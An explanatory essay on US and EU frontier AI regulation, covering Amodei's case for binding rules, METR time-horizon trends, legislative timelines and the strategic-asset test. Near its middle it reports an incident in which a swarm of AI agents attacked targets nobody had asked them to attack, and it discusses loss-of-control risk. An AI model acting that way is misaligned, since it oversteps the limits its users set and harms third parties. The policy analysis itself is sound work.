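# Regulating frontier AI as a strategic technology when capabilities grow faster than laws are made

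## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, proposed laws and official arrangements for the most capable AI models and the few companies that build them. In the United States, as of December 2026, it consists of state statutes, executive orders, voluntary agreements between companies and the White House, and bills that Congress has not passed. Some AI developers, officials and scholars think this is far too little. They argue that democracies should treat the most advanced models as a strategic technology, and that legislatures working at their ordinary speed will not do so in time. A strategic technology is one that changes the security and relative power of states depending on who has it and who is denied it, so governments do not leave it to markets alone. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, makes the case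 at length. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Frontier models, training compute and scaling laws

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about virology. A model at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, which makes the term hard to define in a statute.

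To train such a model, developers start with billions of adjustable numbers (the model's parameters, or weights), feed in text and other data, and repeatedly correct the numbers so that the model gets a little better at predicting the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page of company proposals published with Amodei's essay of the same title, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would take under twelve days.

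Lawmakers like this number because a developer can work it out before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until people have tested it. It is a rough proxy for capability because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. For that reason, Anthropic eventually wants to move to thresholds based on capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

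Scaling laws are observed relationships between compute and performance. Researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of compute and measure how badly each one predicts text it has not seen. This error, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. In its simplest form the curve is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by about 11 percent. Reducing the loss steadily therefore requires compute to keep multiplying.

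The curve describes prediction error. The link between prediction error and useful or dangerous abilities has been observed in past models, but no formula describes it. Amodei's claim goes further than the equation. He writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities as computing power grows, and that over a decade of evidence supports them.

Few companies can pay for training on this scale. The executives President Trump received at the White House in late September 2026 are a reasonable guide to which American companies can. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, through which Elon Musk develops AI. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also attended, but Nvidia matters because it sells chips to the others.

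### What regulating a model involves

A law on frontier models places its duties on the developer. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026 and that Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties in the July version. Developers would have to publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. They would also have to have a framework for managing risk, undergo audits by independent evaluators, report serious safety incidents, and keep assessing risks. An independent evaluator is an outside body, with no financial stake in the developer, that tests the developer's models or reviews its risk assessments.

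Every such proposal has to define which developers it covers. Anthropic would apply its rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up that adapts another company's model would not be covered.

The proposals differ most over what happens when a test goes badly. Under a pure transparency law, the developer publishes the result and then decides whether to release the model. A blocking power lets the government forbid the release. Licensing goes further by requiring a regulator to approve every model before release. The proposals also differ over preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The sponsors of the July bill wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is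 at least as strong as its own proposal, and would leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

### Amodei's argument

Stripped of its illustrations, the central argument of Amodei's essay has five premises.

1. The capability of frontier models grows exponentially. In four years, Amodei writes, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If the scaling laws hold for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".
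2. Legislation takes years. Amodei grants that this is often for the best, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But Congress can spend several years on a law, and by then the technology it set out to govern may have changed beyond recognition. The general name for this mismatch is the pacing problem.
3. Frontier models now have national strategic consequence. The main exhibit is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.
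4. Transparency rules alone are therefore no longer enough. They oblige a developer to disclose its safety procedures, its test results and its serious incidents, and they leave the decision to release in its hands.
5. Governments need binding measures now. Amodei asks for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a legal power to block or reverse a release, on the pattern of aviation safety. Harsher controls, of the kind suited to nuclear material, he holds in reserve.

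The "therefore" is justified only if there is reason to doubt that developers will hold back whatever their own tests show to be dangerous. If they do hold it back, a model can be strategically important and still be safe under disclosure rules. Amodei gives a reason for doubt in a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

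Amodei also asks Congress to act quickly, though he describes it as slow. If it takes several years, a statute based on evidence from 2026 will apply to the models of 2028 or 2029. He argues that visible dangers and a public backlash have made policymakers unusually receptive, so laws could pass much faster than normal. That is a political forecast, and six months later no federal statute had followed. Anthropic's proposals include a more practical answer, which is to start with lighter rules and adapt them as models advance.

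Regulation for public safety is the first of five policy areas in the essay. The others are taxes and the wider economy, faster scientific progress, civil liberties under a state equipped with AI, and the rivalry between democracies and autocracies.

Until 2026 Anthropic had asked for less. It supported transparency laws in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and, early in 2026, Illinois (SB 315), and it pressed for a federal transparency standard. It also backed export controls on AI chips and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. Amodei describes these measures as ways to keep options open and help the world better see what was coming.

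Amodei defends that restraint with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to steer before its effects are known and hard to steer afterward. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could already see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or might act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Detailed rules would probably have targeted the wrong things. His evidence comes from inside Anthropic, whose Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of safety commitments for more capable models. With a fixed list of requirements, he says, items that matter very little could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. The 95 percent figure seems to be illustrative rather than measured. His contrast with statutes is still sound,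 since a company can rewrite its own policy far more easily than a legislature can amend a law. The same worry left him with mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks.

Someone who found this persuasive in 2024 may wonder whether a list of risks drawn up in 2026 will hold up any better. Anthropic's list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei replies that the risks are now clearly here. His evidence in June had been strongest for cyberattacks, where he could point to an actual model. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind.

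In September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up, and he cited two new developments. AI had begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

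Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover, so he has a large commercial interest in their outcome. The Decoder notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering in early June, within days of the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that commercial racing is dangerous but objects that Amodei's company is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei acknowledges that his advocacy draws accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to suit the companies they regulate.

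The suspicion grew in October, when the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the June proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and rejects the defense. The dispute matters a good deal for the details, such as where the thresholds lie and how much the government must prove before it can block a model. It has little bearing on whether capabilities grow exponentially or whether Congress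 is slow, because anyone can check those claims without trusting Anthropic.

### The main positions

Five positions recur in the American debate, and plenty of people hold some mixture of them.

Supporters of binding federal rules want Congress to act now. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that asked the Senate for enforceable standards set by government and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). By early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three proposals before it that would let the government block dangerous models.

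Others rely on transparency and voluntary cooperation, and the White House took roughly this position in the autumn. Six companies signed an accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summarised its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

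Advocates of light regulation prioritize keeping America's lead over China. They fear that heavy regulatory obligations would slow American developers but not their foreign competitors.

Others would apply existing law to the uses of AI and not regulate the models themselves. They argue that fraud, discrimination and defective products are already unlawful, whatever tools someone uses, and that courts and sector regulators can deal with them.

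Finally, some people want to pause frontier development or ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The idea of a pause dates back to at least 2023, when Amodei thought it made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. He now wants to go slower, but he still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

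## How fast AI improves and how fast laws are made

Each of those positions depends partly on a judgment about how quickly models improve and how quickly governments can respond. The speed of lawmaking is easier to measure because the dates are public. There is no agreed unit of AI capability, so researchers use several proxies, all of them incomplete.

### Task time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, counted in a human expert's working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the model on each task six times. Then it fits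 a curve on which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every such task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

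METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which METR rounds to seven months. Using only models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, and since 2024 it was 89. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the evaluation in November. The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That doubling time is slower than the 89-day estimate, but the two come from different sets of tasks. In January, changes in method alone, mainly a new task set but also smaller changes to the testing software and list of models,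 had moved the post-2023 estimate from 165 days to 131.

The estimated growth rate seems more reliable than the estimated time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set had measured human times, and by May METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

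Even so, forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week would be near the top of Cotra's range, though on a different set of tasks.

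Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in capability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Amodei's first premise, that capability grows exponentially, is therefore best read as a claim about particular measures, several of which do grow exponentially.

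METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work, and a computer can check the answers. The November update added some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### Test scores, prices and pretraining loss

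ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard test setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard setup, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

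A score that cannot exceed 100 has no doubling time, and the 30-point gap between Astra's two results came from differences in the setup around the same model. The useful number for lawmakers is the eight months. If a legislature had written this test into a bill in March, scores would have been close to the maximum by the time it voted, unless it acted unusually quickly.

Prices measure how fast an existing ability spreads. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half every 3.2 months. In one example, the cost fell much faster than average. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test went from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of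 Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Falling prices affect how long a dangerous ability stays limited to the few companies a frontier law would cover, though they don't measure what the best model can do.

In November OpenAI released a fourth kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, which is the loss after the first stage of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this loss as a common measure. It is usually expressed as log-perplexity, the average of −log p over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to what came next. OpenAI took its test text from its own code.

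Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability a model gives to the right continuation was rising by about 2 percent a year and is now rising by about 17 percent. Under the scaling curve in the previous section, steady growth in compute would not produce this acceleration, because each further tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount.

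The jump may be less dramatic than it looks. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep rise is catching up, and the line could flatten again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Two broader indexes, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI, show no matching break. METR tentatively explains the gap by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

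Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Measured by loss, OpenAI made little progress between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although the improvement is clear to anyone who has used both models.

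### The legislative record

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on April 21, 2021. The governments of the member states agreed on their position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament voted for the text in March 2024, and the member states approved it in May. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, a little over 39 months after the Commission proposed it.

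After the Act entered into force, its provisions began to apply in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. On July 27, six days before that deadline, an amendment took effect that postponed some of them to December 2, 2027 and others to August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If those dates hold, the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

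California moved faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, just under nine months later. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The transparency duties for frontier developers, the part relevant here, passed even faster because Wiener added them only in July. But SB 53 followed Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took nearly 20 months.

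Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House did pass a bill that week on the energy costs of data centers. Senator John Kennedy thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably also in the session after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). He still planned to try to pass a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch", and hoped it would pass without objection. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

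Writing the rules to carry out a statute sometimes takes longer than passing it. In March 2022 President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies that run essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Congress left it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which companies the law covers, and gave it two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered more than 300,000 organizations, and many of them objected. Four years after the signing, CISA still had not settled the definition.

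### Counting doublings

If a legislature takes T months to pass a law and a measure of AI capability doubles every D months, the measure doubles T/D times before the law passes, growing by a factor of 2^(T/D).

| Law | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force (40 months) | 5.7 doublings, about 52-fold | 11.1 doublings, about 2,200-fold |
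| California, SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's signing (20 months) | 2.9 doublings, about 7-fold | 5.6 doublings, about 47-fold |
| SB 53 alone, introduction to signing (9 months) | 1.3 doublings, about 2.4-fold | 2.5 doublings, about 5.7-fold |

The growth factors are sensitive to small errors in D because D is in the exponent. METR's seven months is rounded from 196 days, or about 6.4 months, and using the unrounded figure raises the growth in the first row from 52-fold to 74-fold. The right-hand column applies today's doubling time to laws passed earlier, so it estimates how far the measure would move during the making of the next law if, for example, Congress took as long as the EU did. Starting from a horizon of one work week, 2,200-fold growth would mean tasks that take one person about 44 years. No test exists for tasks that long, and it would be rash to assume that the trend continues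 that far.

METR's measurements allow a partial check for SB 53. On METR's revised scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, has a time horizon of 214 minutes. The horizon therefore grew at least 3.6-fold while California was considering the bill, which is more than a seven-month doubling time would have predicted for the full nine months of consideration.

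The calculation also assumes a fixed doubling time, but that time may be shrinking because AI now does part of AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result: capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI assistance probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

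These figures show how much a measure grows before a law passes, but they don't show that law cannot keep up, because a law doesn't go out of date each time the measure doubles. A duty to report serious incidents applies as well to a model with a 40-hour horizon as to one with a 40-minute horizon. A list of tests for dangerous capabilities, or a threshold set at the compute of last year's best model, will age much faster. The horizon doesn't measure how long a provision stays useful or how long it takes to revise, and whether law can keep up depends on how those two compare.

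The EU's AI Act has been affected by both fast technical progress and slow work on standards. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so after ChatGPT appeared, legislators had to write a chapter for them while negotiating the rest. The postponement in 2026 happened because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply, and industry was pressing for more time. Those standards would have been late even if models had not improved in 2025.

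Legislative speed varies. California passed SB 53 in less than a quarter of the time the EU took to pass its AI Act, a much broader law. Unless Congress moves at roughly California's pace, its first frontier AI statute will govern models quite unlike the ones its members heard testimony about.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The concern that technology changes faster than the law is much older than chatbots. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant described this pacing problem, with biotechnology and nanotechnology among the main examples. He argued that lawmakers tend to write statutes as if the technology would stay the same, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have been getting slower. American agencies, for example, have to build an ever larger record to defend a new rule against lawsuits, so they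 issue fewer rules and hesitate to reopen old ones.

That second failing matters for AI because a legislature can't avoid it by delegating. People who worry about slow legislatures often recommend leaving the details to an expert agency. Congress did this with the cyber reporting law, and the delay then came from the agency.

The dilemma that Amodei invoked comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The first difficulty is that people don't know early on what a technology will do. The second is that by the time they know, industries, jobs and habits already depend on it. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission's members were competent and dust was a real nuisance, but nobody at the time could have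 reliably predicted suburbs, smog and a century of road deaths.

The pacing problem is a reason to legislate sooner, but Collingridge's first difficulty suggests that an early law may target the wrong harms. Amodei, crediting the economist Friedrich Hayek, adds that regulators often lack the information they need to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective.

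Collingridge thought better forecasting would never solve the problem. Rather than telling governments to wait, he advised people to choose options that they could easily correct once they found out they were wrong. By that standard, a dated threshold that a regulator can revise is a fairly safe choice, but publishing the weights of a very dangerous model would be a bad one, since nobody can recall them.

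### Capability, harm and adoption

A skeptic could fairly say that the doublings in time horizon measure only performance on tests, and a longer horizon does not by itself mean more harm. There is good evidence of a gap between test performance and practical work. METR's *Notes* records a March 2026 finding by its researchers that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on the group's own everyday tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its capability index.

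*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent reliability, the projected horizon for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours. By Naam's estimate, this is 133 times OpenAI's real-world figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When he compared like models with like, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He has no comparable data from Anthropic, and his method depends on converting one index into another. Even if his ratios are ten times too high, the horizons on benchmarks are still well above those in daily work.

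A model can be too unreliable for an employer, who needs it to get things right nearly every time, and still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success. But attempts often aren't independent, as the GPT-5 figures show. A model that always fails at a third of the tasks will also fail at them on the tenth attempt. Retrying therefore helps an attacker less than this calculation suggests, but it still helps. It is well suited to software attacks, because a program can often check immediately whether a break-in worked.

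Another criticism is that adoption takes longer than invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, individuals adopting those products, and whole industries reorganizing around them. Benchmarks measure the first stage, but most economic and social effects come with the last, which usually takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and workflows. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same path, most slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, legislators have more time than the doubling charts imply, and should use it to make institutions more resilient and avoid drastic controls on the models.

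The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that doctors, lawyers and officials had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. The two sides later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built what they called strong AGI (very roughly, AI that can do nearly any job), and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that transparency and auditing were worthwhile in either case.

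The evidence since then is mixed. Kapoor was not surprised by METR's November finding that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. But AI companies can adopt their own products almost immediately. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI, a figure that a July post in METR's *Notes* analyzes. That code speeds up work on the next model.

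The argument that slow adoption gives lawmakers time is strongest for rules about AI in hospitals, hiring and schools. These institutions change slowly, so a law that takes three years can still arrive in time for most of AI's effects on them. The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, the dangers on Anthropic's list, because a handful of users is enough to cause harm. The bills before Congress are mostly about these dangers.

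### Slow laws and hasty ones

Some people defend slow lawmaking, and they have good examples. If the EU had adopted the Commission's proposal within a year, its AI law would have had no provisions on the models that now matter most. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to an expert report, and then to a narrower law supported by Anthropic, one of the companies it covers. In both cases, the extra time gave legislators information they couldn't have had at the start.

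But legislatures don't always use a delay to deliberate. Little of the four years after the cyber reporting law went into reconsidering its purpose. While a legislature waits, companies keep releasing models and customers keep building on them, which creates Collingridge's second difficulty. The EU deliberated for more than three years and still had to amend its Act before the main duties began. The delay clearly helped with the Act's content, but did much less for the machinery needed to apply it.

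Legislatures can also act very quickly when they are frightened. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. In 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue the financial system 18 days after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Even 45 days is less than half of a 3.6-month doubling time. On this view, the pacing problem solves itself because lawmakers will act once the danger is obvious.

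Legislatures may well act quickly in a crisis, but the quality of the laws they pass this way is uneven. The government relied on one section of the PATRIOT Act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorized this, and Congress ended the program that June, nearly 14 years after passing the Act. The 2008 bank rescue law did better, partly because it was so loosely worded. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets, soon decided that buying shares in banks would work better, and found that the law allowed it. That wide discretion let the Treasury correct its plan, but people fear giving the government the same sort of discretion over AI models.

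Waiting for a crisis also makes sense only if the first one is survivable and a new law could still prevent the next. That was true of bank failures but might not be true of an engineered pathogen. Laws passed quickly can also be slow to take effect. Congress passed the cyber reporting law in response to a ransomware attack that shut down Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the East Coast's fuel, in May 2021. Biden signed it ten months after the attack, but in spring 2026 CISA was still deciding whom it covered.

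## Is advanced AI a strategic technology?

Amodei's case for acting quickly depends heavily on his third premise, that frontier models are now strategically important to countries, because slow lawmaking does less harm when a technology has little bearing on national security. Politicians use the word "strategic" loosely because it attracts money and attention, so the premise needs a test that some technologies would fail.

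### A test for strategic assets

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a formula for deciding what deserves attention from the highest levels of government:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is what an asset adds to a country's economic or military strength. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision. When an externality is large, companies and individual military services pursuing their own interests will do too much or too little from the country's point of view. Nationalization here means how much the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

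An asset must score well on all three factors to be strategic, because the factors are multiplied together. If each is scored from 0 to 1, an asset with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets about 0.08, while one that scores 0.6 on all three gets about 0.22. (These numbers are only illustrative, since Ding and Dafoe give no way of measuring the factors.) Infantry need machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they need no special attention from the state. Companies underfund basic science, but it isn't strategic either, because rival countries can read the same journals.

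Ding and Dafoe describe three ways a strategic externality arises. High barriers to entry may keep latecomers out, as with aircraft engines, where Chinese firms still lagged despite government support. An asset may bring benefits across the economy that its builders can't charge for, as American railroads did. Or a country may depend on a few suppliers whom an enemy could cut off. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates before the First World War, and Britain's wartime blockade kept them from German explosives makers.

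A high score means that a government needs to step in, not that the asset is powerful. Ding and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons can score low because states may already take full account of their effects. Calling frontier AI strategic in this sense means claiming that AI companies, left alone, will make choices that weaken their country against its rivals.

### Chips, weights and hosted access

The test works badly on anything as broad as "AI", so it makes more sense to score AI's components separately. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports. The limits covered standard machines that many countries made, and they held back new European suppliers who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, officials overlooked rayon until 1988, when a clothing company called Avtex announced that it was closing and they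 realized that nobody else made a fiber needed for missiles and rockets.

Advanced chips rank high on all three factors. Developers need them in huge numbers to train and run frontier models. Few companies can make them, and much of the production is in Taiwan, but a buyer looking for the best price has little reason to plan for a blockade. A seller earns revenue from exports without bearing the military consequences. Chips are also rivalrous, because a chip in one country's data center can't be in another's.

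A government can't choose a policy from a technology's high strategic score alone. Ding and Dafoe give the example of chipmaking equipment. American firms had about half the world market, which gave Washington leverage over China. But those firms also needed sales to stay ahead, and restricting sales could hand the business to competitors in Europe and Japan. Whether denying chips to China has worked is a separate question, which depends on enforcement and substitutes.

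Model weights are harder to score. They matter a great deal while the model is near the frontier. A developer whose weights are stolen loses business, but its country may also lose a military advantage, so the developer will probably spend less on security than the country would want. Nationalization, Ding and Dafoe's term for how far the benefits stay within one country, depends almost entirely on secrecy. It falls close to zero once a developer publishes the weights, because every country can then use them. An open-weight model can therefore be dangerous without being strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense.

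With hosted access, customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. The developer can watch for misuse and cut people off. But the developer earns the fee while a third party may suffer the harm, and a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). I would rank hosted access below chips as a candidate for nationalization if it weren't for the customer's side of the arrangement.

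A country whose banks and hospitals run on foreign AI models depends on them much as Germany depended on imported nitrates. Such a service can therefore leave its buyer seriously vulnerable even if it is only a modest asset to its seller.

### The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview

The main evidence offered in 2026 concerns cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic reported that it had used Claude Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers. Many were critical, and they were found in every major operating system and web browser. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete, working attacks. This was a major reason Anthropic withheld a general release and started with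 Project Glasswing, a program to help defenders secure important software.

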